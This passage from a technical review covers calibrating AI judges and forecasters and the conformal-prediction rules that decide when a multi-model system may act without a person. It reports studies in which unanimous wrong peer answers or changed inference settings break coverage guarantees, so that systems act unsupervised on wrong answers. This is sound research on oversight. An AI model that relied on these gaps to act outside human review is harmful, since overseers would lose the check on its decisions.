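The best temperature can also vary widely between tasks for a single model. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found that the best temperature for the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A stated confidence of 95% stays at about 95% with the science temperature but falls to 58% with the TruthfulQA temperature. Shen also used the science questions to choose acceptance thresholds meant to keep errors below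 20% of accepted answers. When these thresholds were applied to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

A model trained to be calibrated can still be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on others. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses among options and returns a probability for each. Its maker says it was trained for calibration. Jev's calibration error was 0.020 on short Portuguese commands to a voice assistant, but between 0.076 and 0.171 on news headlines, financial tweets, political claims and Portuguese news stories that might be fake. Laya, an open model of the same type, had an error between 0.006 and 0.048 across all five tasks when Brom and Weigang refitted its temperature on labelled examples from each.

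### Why unlabelled answers cannot guarantee a repair

An overseer usually has plenty of answers from the new task but doesn't know which are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled answers alone. Two worlds could have the same labelled data from the old task and the same unlabelled data from the new one, where every case looks identical and gets the same score. If a quarter of the new answers are right in one world and three quarters are right in the other, no method can tell from this data which world it is in.

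Any method receives identical data in both worlds, so it must report the same confidence in both. If it reports 50%, it is off by 25 percentage points in each. Any other number is further from the truth in one of them, so the calibration error is at least 25 points in at least one world. This also holds for a method that picks its number at random, because any number it picks is off by at least 25 points in one of the two worlds.

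An assumption about how the tasks differ can rule out one of the worlds, but the overseer has to choose the right assumption. Suppose half the answers on the old task are right, and the judge gives a high score to 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer with a high score then has an 80% chance of being right, and one with a low score has a 20% chance. On the new task, the judge gives a high score to 35% of answers.

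Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but each kind of case is as likely to be right as before. If the score captures the kind of case, a high score still means an 80% chance of being right, and accuracy on the new task is 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 20% = 41%. Under label shift, the share of right answers changes, but right and wrong answers each get high scores as often as before. Accuracy must then be 25% to produce the observed 35% of high scores (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%), and a high score means only a 57% chance of being right. The unlabelled data are equally consistent with both kinds of shift.

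Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined from unlabelled data only if the assumptions about the shift fix the probability of each label for every input. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. If accuracy was 80%, then 80% of old cases lie above the threshold. The method then uses the share of new cases above the same threshold as its estimate of accuracy on new data. Its predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on standard image and text benchmarks. An overseer could use such an estimate as a warning, but couldn't tell from unlabelled data whether it fails on the current shift.

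### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift there is an exact remedy. Importance weighting fits the correction on old cases but counts each one according to how much more common cases like it are on the new task:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad \text{average loss on new} = \text{average of } w(x) \times \text{loss on old}$$

Suppose 80% of the old task's questions are short and 20% are long, and the proportions are reversed on the new task. Short questions get a weight of 0.25 and long ones a weight of 4. If the model is right on 90% of short questions and 50% of long ones, its accuracy on the old task is 82%. The weighted accuracy is 0.8 × 0.25 × 90% + 0.2 × 4 × 50% = 58%, which is the accuracy on the new task. This works only if every kind of new case also occurs among the old ones, because otherwise there are no old examples of that kind to weight.

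To check their implementation, Afrin and Shihab simulated a covariate shift strong enough for weighting to matter. Ordinary Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.324, while weighted Platt scaling reached 0.256, as good as with perfectly known weights. On the real transfers, ordinary and weighted Platt scaling both scored 0.362.

The weights had no effect because the tasks had nothing in common. To estimate them, Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to tell old questions from new ones using their words and word pairs, and in the typical transfer it separated the two perfectly. No mathematics problem resembled a programming exercise more than the others did, so all the mathematics problems got nearly the same weight. The median effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, was 23.9 out of 24. A high value is usually good, but here it meant that the weighted fit was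 essentially the same as the ordinary fit. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) calls covariate shift "often meaningless" for this reason. No picture belongs to both a collection of house numbers and a collection of handwritten digits, so the chance of a label in one has no connection to its chance in the other.

A richer description of the questions might reveal some overlap, such as a shared need for arithmetic. A standard correction that assumes label shift instead was the only method that made the average Brier score worse on the real transfers, by 0.023, and it did harm in about half of them.

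Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into the same problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation* when they reweighted logged chatbot answers from one system to estimate the quality of others. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%. The weighted estimates still put only 47% of pairs of systems in the right order, no better than chance, because the logged system had rarely written the kinds of answers typical of the others. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge put 94% of pairs in the right order.

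### Few labels to fit, many to verify

A temperature is a single number, so it can be estimated usefully from a few labels. Ma and colleagues found large improvements from 50 labelled examples. They needed fewer for hard problems than for easy ones, because a small random sample of easy problems may contain hardly any of the confident mistakes that reveal overconfidence.

Verifying the result takes far more labels. The difference in accuracy between the tasks would give an overseer only a weak warning. In Afrin and Shihab's main transfers, its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and on the second model's answers the correlation was 0.09. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better predictor for both answering models. Both measures use target labels that could instead be used to fit a temperature.

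They also built a certificate that rejects a transferred map when its calibration error must exceed a chosen tolerance. Calibration error is never smaller than the difference between accuracy and average confidence, so the certificate uses these two quantities to compute a lower bound on the error. The bound is the change in accuracy between the tasks minus the change in average confidence, any mismatch on the old task and an allowance for sampling error. With 16 labels per task and six candidate maps, that allowance is 2.67. Accuracy can't change by more than 1, so the certificate could not reject any map, and it rejected none in 2,688 real checks. In simulations built from the judges' records, with 1,024 labels per task and a tolerance of 0.10, it rejected 13% of the bad maps.

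Much of this weakness comes from checking indirectly, through the old task. With labels from the new task, an overseer can compare accuracy and average confidence there directly. The same statistics then give an allowance of 0.11 at 1,024 labels, down from 0.33. The 13% is therefore a poor guide to what checking requires.

Landesberg and Narayan fitted a correction to a judge's scores on one chatbot's answers, then used a small labelled sample from each of four other chatbots to test whether the corrected scores were right on average. The correction passed for three of them but failed for one deliberately made unhelpful, whose corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average. The labels came from GPT-5, so the test measures agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

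A judge whose average confidence matches its accuracy can still be miscalibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a judge assigns 25% confidence to half the answers and 75% to the other half, but the first half are correct 75% of the time and the second half 25%. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, but its calibration error is 0.5.

### Why the measured error can be too low

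The same cancellation can occur inside the bins used to measure calibration error. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 80% to 90%. Half its answers have 80% confidence and are right 90% of the time, and half have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the bin contributes no measured error, although every confidence in it is off by 10 points.

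Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, apart from sampling error, grouping confidences into bins can make the calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case in which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with Platt scaling. Its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. They used root-mean-square calibration error, and the ordinary ECE also rose with finer bins.

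One remedy is to fit a smooth function and then replace its outputs with the average in each bin, so the corrected model can report only a limited set of values. An overseer can then measure the error at each value. Judges that state round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9 already mostly report a small set of values, and rescaling doesn't increase the number of distinct scores. Hidden calibration error is a greater danger with token probabilities and image classifiers, whose confidence varies continuously.

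Small samples inflate measured calibration error. Afrin and Shihab measured it with four bins of six answers each. If a perfectly calibrated judge gave every answer 50% confidence, the six answers in a bin usually wouldn't split evenly between right and wrong, and the measured error would average about 0.16. They therefore treat the Brier score, which uses no bins, as a main outcome. Kumar and colleagues show that subtracting an estimate of the bias reduces the number of labels needed to measure calibration error, so that it grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it.

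An overseer who accepts answers above a threshold can test the error rate among accepted answers directly. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 5% takes 59 labelled accepted answers with no errors, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Shen used 200 labels for each of 22 combinations of model and task, and allowed for the search over thresholds. An error rate of at most 20% could be guaranteed for only three combinations, and a rate of at most 10% for none.

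Such a guarantee holds only for the kind of data the labels came from. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold on English commands that was meant to keep Jev's accuracy among accepted answers at 95% or more, then used it on the same commands in 51 other languages and regional variants. Calibration error stayed at or below 0.030 in all of them, but accuracy among accepted answers reached 95% in only eight. It was 96.2% in English, so a drop of little more than one percentage point was enough to miss the target.

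## Forecasts averaged across runs and sharpened by a fixed constant

Target labels for forecasts can be very slow to arrive, because nobody knows the outcome until the event happens or its deadline passes. A developer can avoid the wait by correcting the forecasts with a constant chosen in advance. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this at a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, and describe it in *AIA Forecaster*.

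The system runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each yes/no question. Each run searches the news, reasons about what it finds and gives a probability. Another language model, the supervisor, then reads the reasoning from all ten runs, looks for disagreements and searches for facts that could settle them, such as how often similar events have happened. It proposes a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new probability only if that rating is high, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten.

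The last step multiplies the log-odds of the averaged forecast by the square root of 3, about 1.73. Alur and colleagues call this Platt scaling. Since it adds no shift, it is also temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.58. A forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, which become 1.47, or 81%. A forecast of 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays at 50%. Forecasting researchers call this extremizing, or sharpening. It lifts an average of 85% past an overseer's fixed threshold of 95%.

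Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions about future events. The uncorrected average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed constant | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on an older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

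This supports a transferred correction better than the tests on AI judges did. The constant came from theory and was not fitted to these questions, yet it did almost as well as scaling fitted on the benchmark itself. Scaling fitted on the older benchmark still gave more than half of the constant's improvement, but isotonic regression, the more flexible method, gave almost no improvement when fitted on the same data.

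The improvement from scaling may be smaller than the table shows. Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 as the score of both the scaled average and the complete system, which includes the supervisor. The supervisor alone scored 0.1125. If the 0.1076 includes the supervisor's work, scaling improved the score by 0.0049 rather than 0.0064.

### Why an average can be too cautious

Suppose an event has an even chance before anyone looks at the evidence. Two forecasters each find a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%, so their average is 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, or 84%. Doubling the log-odds of the average gives the same answer. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would already be right, and any sharpening would make the forecast overconfident.

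The right multiplier therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Alur and colleagues took their constant from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), which looks for rules that work reasonably well when the person combining the forecasts doesn't know how much evidence is shared. The guarantee assumes a known prior (the probability before anyone saw evidence) and diminishing returns, meaning that each further expert's evidence adds less to what the others already provide. According to the summary in the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), averaging the forecasts and then moving the average away from the prior gives a much better guarantee than any method that lacks the prior.

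The AIA Forecaster moves the average away from 50% whatever the prior is, which can be the wrong direction. If events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 20%, someone with both sets of evidence would say 36%. The constant moves their average forecast of 20% down to 8%.

Alur and colleagues put more weight on another reason for sharpening, which is that language models hedge. They suspect post-training causes this. In one of their examples, o3 had evidence of a better than 99% chance that a swimming world record would last the week. It settled on 98%, then cut that to 97% to allow for unknowns. Their other example is weaker. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, and the index did rise, but the forecast was close to the historical rate, which o3 had put at about 61%.

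Hedging by language models is probably only part of the explanation. Alur and colleagues also sharpened the median forecasts of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) on the same questions. The best multiplier for these forecasts was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. People don't go through post-training, so some of the caution must come from pooling, from the questions or from a habit that people share.

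### When sharpening pays

For a single event, sharpening helps only if the forecast is already on the right side of 50%, as Alur and colleagues say, but a set of forecasts can be on the right side most of the time and still score worse after sharpening. If an event forecast at 70% happens, sharpening lowers the squared error from 0.09 to 0.035. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.66, a change about three times as large. Sharpening forecasts of 70% therefore improves their average score only if more than about 76% of the events happen. Perfectly calibrated 70% forecasts are on the right side seven times out of ten, so sharpening worsens their score.

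In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same constant to newer forecasts as a comparison for a different method they were testing. It worsened the Brier score of GPT-5.1's forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The difference is small and they report no interval for it, but it shows no sign of the earlier improvement.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
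| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | 498 from ForecastBench, July 2024 | 1,587 from ForecastBench, May to July 2026 |
| Forecast before sharpening | Ten runs combined | One run |
| Brier score | 0.1140 → 0.1076 | 0.1517 → 0.1542 |

Yuan and colleagues say they sharpened ensemble means, but their formula uses a single run, and 0.1517 is the single-run score. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Neither reason for pooling and then sharpening applies to a single run, because there is no separate evidence to combine and the constant magnifies random error that averaging would have reduced.

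The published scores allow a rough estimate of that random error. If each run's error is a part shared by all runs plus independent noise, averaging ten runs removes 90% of what the noise adds to the Brier score. The drop from 0.1517 to 0.1417 then implies that noise added about 0.011 to GPT-5.1's single-run score. For o3, the drop from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 for ten implies about 0.005. So the 2026 test applied the constant to forecasts that were much noisier than the averages it was meant for.

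That makes the use of a single run a good candidate for the cause, but the evidence can't separate it from other possible causes. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3, and its instructions warned that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. The questions also differed, as did their weighting, because Yuan and colleagues gave questions from prediction markets and questions from datasets equal weight. Sharpening either their ten-run average or single runs of o3 would have tested the role of averaging directly, but neither paper reports either result. The 2026 test does rule out the idea that language models hedge so reliably that the constant improves every forecast they make.

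Results from other systems suggest that averaging alone doesn't make sharpening safe either. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, also combined several runs per question on ForecastBench. Fitted Platt scaling brought no clear overall gain for Gemini-3.1-Pro and small gains for Kimi K2.5. In preliminary tests, a supervisor modelled on the AIA Forecaster's did worse than a simple average.

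Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, corrected their averages in the opposite direction. Their panel of language models gave events too high a probability, on questions where most events did not happen. They move every average towards 30%, by half the distance if it is above 30% and by a fifth if it is below. An average of 70% becomes 50% in their system and 81% in the AIA Forecaster. They chose the constants for this correction on 250 questions from a prediction market and applied them unchanged to 231 questions from another benchmark. The complete system beat its strongest rival on both sets, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

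### A check that needs no outcomes

Sharpening the forecasts with the constant also made GPT-5.1's forecasts less consistent with each other. Yuan and colleagues asked the model for the probability that each event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100%. The mean squared difference between their sum and 100% was 0.047 before sharpening, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points, and 0.076 after, an increase of 61%.

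Suppose the model gives an event 70% and its negation 40%. Sharpening turns these into 81% and 33%, so the total rises from 110% to 114%. A pair that adds up to 100%, such as 70% and 30%, still adds up to 100% afterwards. The constant therefore can't create this kind of inconsistency, but it enlarges differences near the middle of the scale by a factor of up to 1.73.

Sharpening reduced the error by 5% on questions with several possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. This could be because the probabilities tended to add up to more than 100%. For example, four outcomes at 35% each total 140%, and sharpening lowers them to about 25.5% each, for a total of 102%. An overseer can run both checks on the day of the forecast. The checks can expose forecasts that must be wrong somewhere, but a model's forecasts can also be consistent and still wrong.

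### Averaging leaves shared errors in place

Averaging can never make the Brier score worse than that of the typical forecast in the average. If two runs give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. The squared error of their average, 70%, is 0.09. How much averaging helps depends on how similar the errors are. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average's error is

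$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Averaging ten forecasts cuts the error variance by 90% if their errors are independent (r = 0), but by only 45% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of forecasts can cut the variance by more than half. Averaging does not reduce an error that every forecast shares, and sharpening then makes the average more confident in that error.

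When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1, the squared gap between events and their negations fell by 76%, close to the 90% expected if the runs' errors were independent. The error on questions with several outcomes fell by only 21%, so most of that error must have been common to all ten runs.

Giving each forecaster different evidence can reduce the correlation. Li and colleagues split the documents on each question into a common pool and private sets, one for each member of the panel. They model each member's error as a weighted sum of an error from the common documents, with weight ρ, and an independent error from the private ones, with weight 1 − ρ. If the two sources are equally noisy, the correlation between members is

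$$r = \frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2 + (1-\rho)^2}$$

This is 0.5 when half the documents are shared and 1 when all are. In their experiments, the Brier score was about the same with 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents shared, but clearly worse when every member read everything. The members also exchange arguments, and models that read each other's answers can be misled together.

The gains from averaging are less certain when the forecasters differ in skill. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested language models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers used each model's 870 choices to rank the projects, then later compared the ranking with the money raised. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a rank correlation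 of 0.74.

Combining the top three models gave a lower correlation than that, as did combining all the models or adding the human evaluators. Pairing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Pairing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best human expert, who had scored 0.45, gave 0.67. Weaker forecasters pulled the combined ranking away from the best forecaster's ranking, and similar forecasters had few independent errors to cancel. The GPT-5 models' rankings, except the smallest model's, correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97.

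The best single model is a demanding standard, because nobody knew which model it was until the projects closed. The average model scored about 0.51. The models' order in a second tournament, with 26 projects, matched the first only moderately (a correlation of 0.54), so an overseer would have taken some risk by picking the earlier winner. The tournament also measured rankings rather than probabilities, so it isn't evidence about calibration. The AIA Forecaster avoids unequal skill by averaging runs of one model, but those runs share whatever that model gets wrong.

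### Agreement between answers as a measure of confidence

Repeated runs can also provide a confidence for answers that aren't probabilities. If a model gives the same answer to a mathematics problem in 90 of 100 attempts, an overseer can treat that as 90% confidence. But sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that needs only two answers per question during fitting, one during use, and no labels.

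Zollo and colleagues sample two answers to each question in the fitting set and record only whether the two agree. An answer's starting score can be the model's average token probability or the output of a probe they train to predict agreement. A single result is weak evidence about that question, but if answers that score about 0.8 agree with a second attempt 60% of the time, then 60% estimates the average rate of agreement at that score. Isotonic regression fits this relationship, and the fitted map converts a new answer's score into an expected rate of agreement.

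They tested nine reasoning models on up to five sets of mathematics and factual questions. Refitting token probabilities to agreement cut the average calibration error from 0.197 to 0.069, close to the 0.051 that a similar method reached with true labels. AUROC stayed at about 0.65. The probe's calibration error was slightly higher, at 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.685, or 0.708 when they trained it on five answers per question. Sampling 100 answers to each new question gave the best AUROC, 0.836. Huang and colleagues measured only 0.51 for disagreement among post-trained models' answers, so the value of agreement evidently depends a great deal on the models and the questions.

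Zollo and colleagues then fitted the method on one kind of data and used it on another, moving between groups of languages, between two sets of mathematics problems and between three sets of factual questions.

| Calibration error after a shift | Languages | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities refitted to agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
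| Probe refitted to agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The refitted token probabilities did best when the data stayed the same, but they were worse than the raw ones when the mathematics problems changed. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs from one problem set to another, which is how a fitted map usually fails. The probe held up better, though on mathematics it barely improved on the raw probabilities. Sampling new answers had the lowest error after every shift. It takes more computation, but it uses no fitted map that could go out of date and gives the overseer fresh evidence about the question at hand.

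Even fresh agreement measures only how often a model gives the same answer. Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough fitting data from the same source, the confidence their method reports will match the rate of agreement, but the proof doesn't cover correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would get a reported confidence of about 95% for that answer. Such repeated errors seem more common with facts than with calculations. On unshifted data, agreement among 100 answers had a calibration error of 0.037 on mathematics, about the same as the method fitted with true labels. On factual questions its error was 0.144, more than twice the 0.064 for the method fitted with true labels.

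## A coverage guarantee for models that read each other's answers

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of one, comes with a guarantee about coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer. The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. For multiple-choice questions it takes three steps, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021):

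1. Take held-out questions with known answers, and record the probability the model gives to the correct option of each.
2. Choose a threshold that the desired share of these probabilities reach.
3. For a new question, return every option whose probability reaches the threshold.

Suppose the target is 80% and there are nine held-out questions. The model gave the correct options probabilities of 95%, 92%, 88%, 81%, 74%, 66%, 52%, 30% and 8%. The threshold's rank is the target times one more than the number of questions, rounded up. That is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest value, 30%. If the model gives the options of a new question 55%, 35%, 7% and 3%, the set contains the first two. If it gives them 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, the set is empty.

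The proof needs the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The new question's correct option is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among the ten probabilities. It reaches the threshold if it ranks eighth or higher, which has a chance of 8 in 10. In general, with n held-out cases, a target miss rate of α and no ties,

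$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{correct option is in the set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This probability is an average over possible held-out sets and new cases. It doesn't guarantee the same coverage for each kind of question. If 80% of questions are easy and always covered, and 20% are hard and covered half the time, coverage is 90%. It also doesn't determine how often a single-option set is right. If half the sets contain all four options, and the other half contain one option that is right 80% of the time, coverage is again 90%.

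### Acting when one option remains

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the sets to decide when a group of models may act without a person. If one option remains in the set, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none remains, it triggers a full review. Three language models debated each question over four rounds, and the system averaged the probabilities they stated. The researchers set a separate threshold for each round.

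They tested the rule on 4,158 ten-option questions from eight subjects, with a coverage target of 95%. The models ended the debate unanimous and wrong on 586 questions, and the set held more than one option in 81.9% of these cases. It also held more than one option in 31.9% of the cases where the models were unanimous and right. A simpler rule, acting when the top option had a probability of at least 95% and flagging the question otherwise, flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous right answers. The conformal threshold therefore added little to the decision about when to act, though it also gave the person a shortlist.

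In mathematics, the rule flagged only four of the 35 unanimous errors. The models were so accurate there that sets averaging 1.01 options covered 94.5% of the answers. A 95% target allows one miss in 20, and the procedure does not have to flag errors once the misses are within that allowance.

### Thresholds set on models answering alone

The debate thresholds came from models that had already read each other's answers, so the held-out and test cases had gone through the same process. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested what happens when the process differs. They set thresholds using four open models' solo answers to science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. They then showed the models the same questions with messages from peers who all gave the same wrong answer.

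Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or were all correct. In a broader test with six models and seven kinds of task, coverage fell to 69.8% when the peers were unanimously wrong.

This can happen with the 30% threshold from the nine-question example. Suppose a model answering alone gives the correct option 55% and a wrong one 35%. Both stay in the set, so the system asks a person. After reading its peers' answers, the model gives the correct option 20% and the wrong one 75%. Only the wrong option stays in the set, so the system acts on it.

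When each model had its own threshold, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Neither accuracy nor confidence when answering alone predicted which models would lose coverage. How often a model switched its answer under pressure was a better predictor, usually even when Hu and Su measured switching on a different task. An overseer could measure this before choosing a model, although the evidence comes from only six models at a time.

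Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and set one threshold for the average, but this did not help. The pooled system's coverage still fell from 90.1% to 75.7%, almost exactly the mean of the four models' individual coverage. Averaging did not remove the error because all four models had read the same wrong answer and moved towards it.

Coverage fell most on the questions where the pooled system had been least sure. In the tenth of questions where its probability for the correct option lay just above the threshold, Hu and Su found that coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, compared with 100% to 97.3% among the most confident 30%. The guarantee never applied to such a group separately, but coverage in it was close to the target before the peers appeared, so the peers caused the loss. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because the group contained only about 30 of the roughly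 300 questions in the pooled test, and the 47.4% had a standard deviation of 21 points across random splits of the data. But coverage in the corresponding group also fell for each of the four models individually.

Hu and Su then applied the rule of acting when one option remains. The pooled system acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of the cases where the peers had switched its top answer from right to wrong. The figure was 71.4% for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on its own.

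The 12.1% understates the problem because the pooled system seldom acted alone. It did so on 9.2% of questions, down from 44.6%. Each test split had about 150 questions, so the system acted alone on roughly 14. About 64 of the 150 had switched, and 12.1% of those is about eight questions on which it acted alone and chose a wrong answer supplied by the peers. By this estimate, more than half of its unsupervised actions were wrong.

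This result doesn't refute the debate method as Wang and colleagues published it, since they calibrated on models that had read their peers. But their guarantee also assumes the debate process stays the same, so it would no longer hold if the peers became less reliable after calibration.

### Why weighting the questions cannot repair it

In Hu and Su's test, the questions are the same before and after, so every importance weight is 1 and the weighted threshold equals the ordinary one. The model's scores for those questions have changed, but weights based on the questions can't correct for that.

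An overseer could treat the peers' messages as part of the input. The new inputs would then differ from the old ones, but reweighting the held-out cases would not correct for this, because none of them would contain messages. Hu and Su add that someone who chooses the messages deliberately can change them after the overseer has estimated the weights.

Setting the threshold on answers that the models gave under the same pressure did restore coverage:

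| Pooled system, 90% target | Answering alone | Wrong peers, old threshold | Wrong peers, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Coverage, low-confidence tenth | 87.3% | 47.4% | 83.9% |
| Average options in the set (of 4) | – | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Questions on which it acts alone | 44.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Acts on the wrong answer, switched cases | – | 12.1% | 2.6% |

The new threshold keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.9%, compared with 10.3% before. The repair therefore makes the sets large enough to include the right answer, while the models remain as misled as they were. Hu and Su stress that the repair removes nearly all of the system's autonomy, but most of that loss came earlier, when the peers' messages cut independent action from 44.6% to 9.2%.

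They also argue that the overseer would have to know in advance which questions will come under pressure. This seems stricter than necessary, because an overseer could use the looser threshold on every question. Coverage would then stay at 90% or more with or without pressure, though the sets would be larger for all questions. The overseer would still need labelled answers from models under pressure similar to what they will face later.

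### A change of settings can do the same damage

Coverage can fall far below its target even when models don't read each other's answers. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied only the temperature and the quantization, the numerical precision of the stored parameters, which companies often lower to save memory. They tested eight small models on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 90.2% when the threshold came from the same settings as the test, but averaged 63.9% when it came from other settings, and 50.8% with the worst choice of settings. On three other benchmarks, the averages for mismatched settings were closer to the target.

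Temperature scaling is itself such a change. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 30%, the only other option has 70%, and the threshold for inclusion is 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct option falls to about 16% and is excluded from the prediction set. An overseer who refits the temperature must therefore also recompute the conformal threshold.

Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly all their tests by calibrating under each of 12 combinations of settings and using the loosest of the resulting thresholds. This protects against every combination on the list, but it makes the sets larger. The list also has to be complete, which is much harder to achieve for the things other models might say than for settings.

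### Methods for a change of subject or mixture

Several conformal methods allow the new data to differ from the old, and each replaces exchangeability with a different assumption. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, and use it to give more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones.

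The method also gives an imaginary case with the worst possible score the same weight as the most heavily weighted real case. If only a few old questions resemble the new ones, the imaginary case carries a large share of the total weight, which loosens the threshold and makes the method more cautious.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on 272 pairs of subjects, setting the threshold on one subject and using it on the other. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction missed its 90% target in more than half the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model but made the prediction sets modestly larger. The method needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject, and it assumes that a model's scores behave alike on similar questions. Misleading answers from peers violate the second assumption, because identical questions then get different scores.

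*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the new data contain the same groups as before in different proportions. Suppose a threshold covers 98% of easy cases and 66% of hard ones. If three quarters of cases are easy, coverage is 90%. If three quarters are hard, it falls to 74%, although nothing has changed within either group. The method uses a classifier to estimate the new proportions, then loosens the threshold until coverage weighted by those proportions is back at the target.

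The proof requires labelled cases from every group and a classifier whose estimates of the group proportions are right on average. In tests on ImageNet pictures with 26 groups and 100 different mixtures, the method held its 95% target where ordinary conformal prediction often missed it. A second version needs no group labels and instead weights old cases by their similarity to the new one. It kept coverage close to the target in most mixtures, but its coverage has not been proven. Neither version can handle a group that is absent from the old data, such as questions a model answers after reading misleading answers from its peers.

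### Updating the threshold as outcomes arrive

An overseer who learns the right answer soon after each decision can drop all assumptions about the data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

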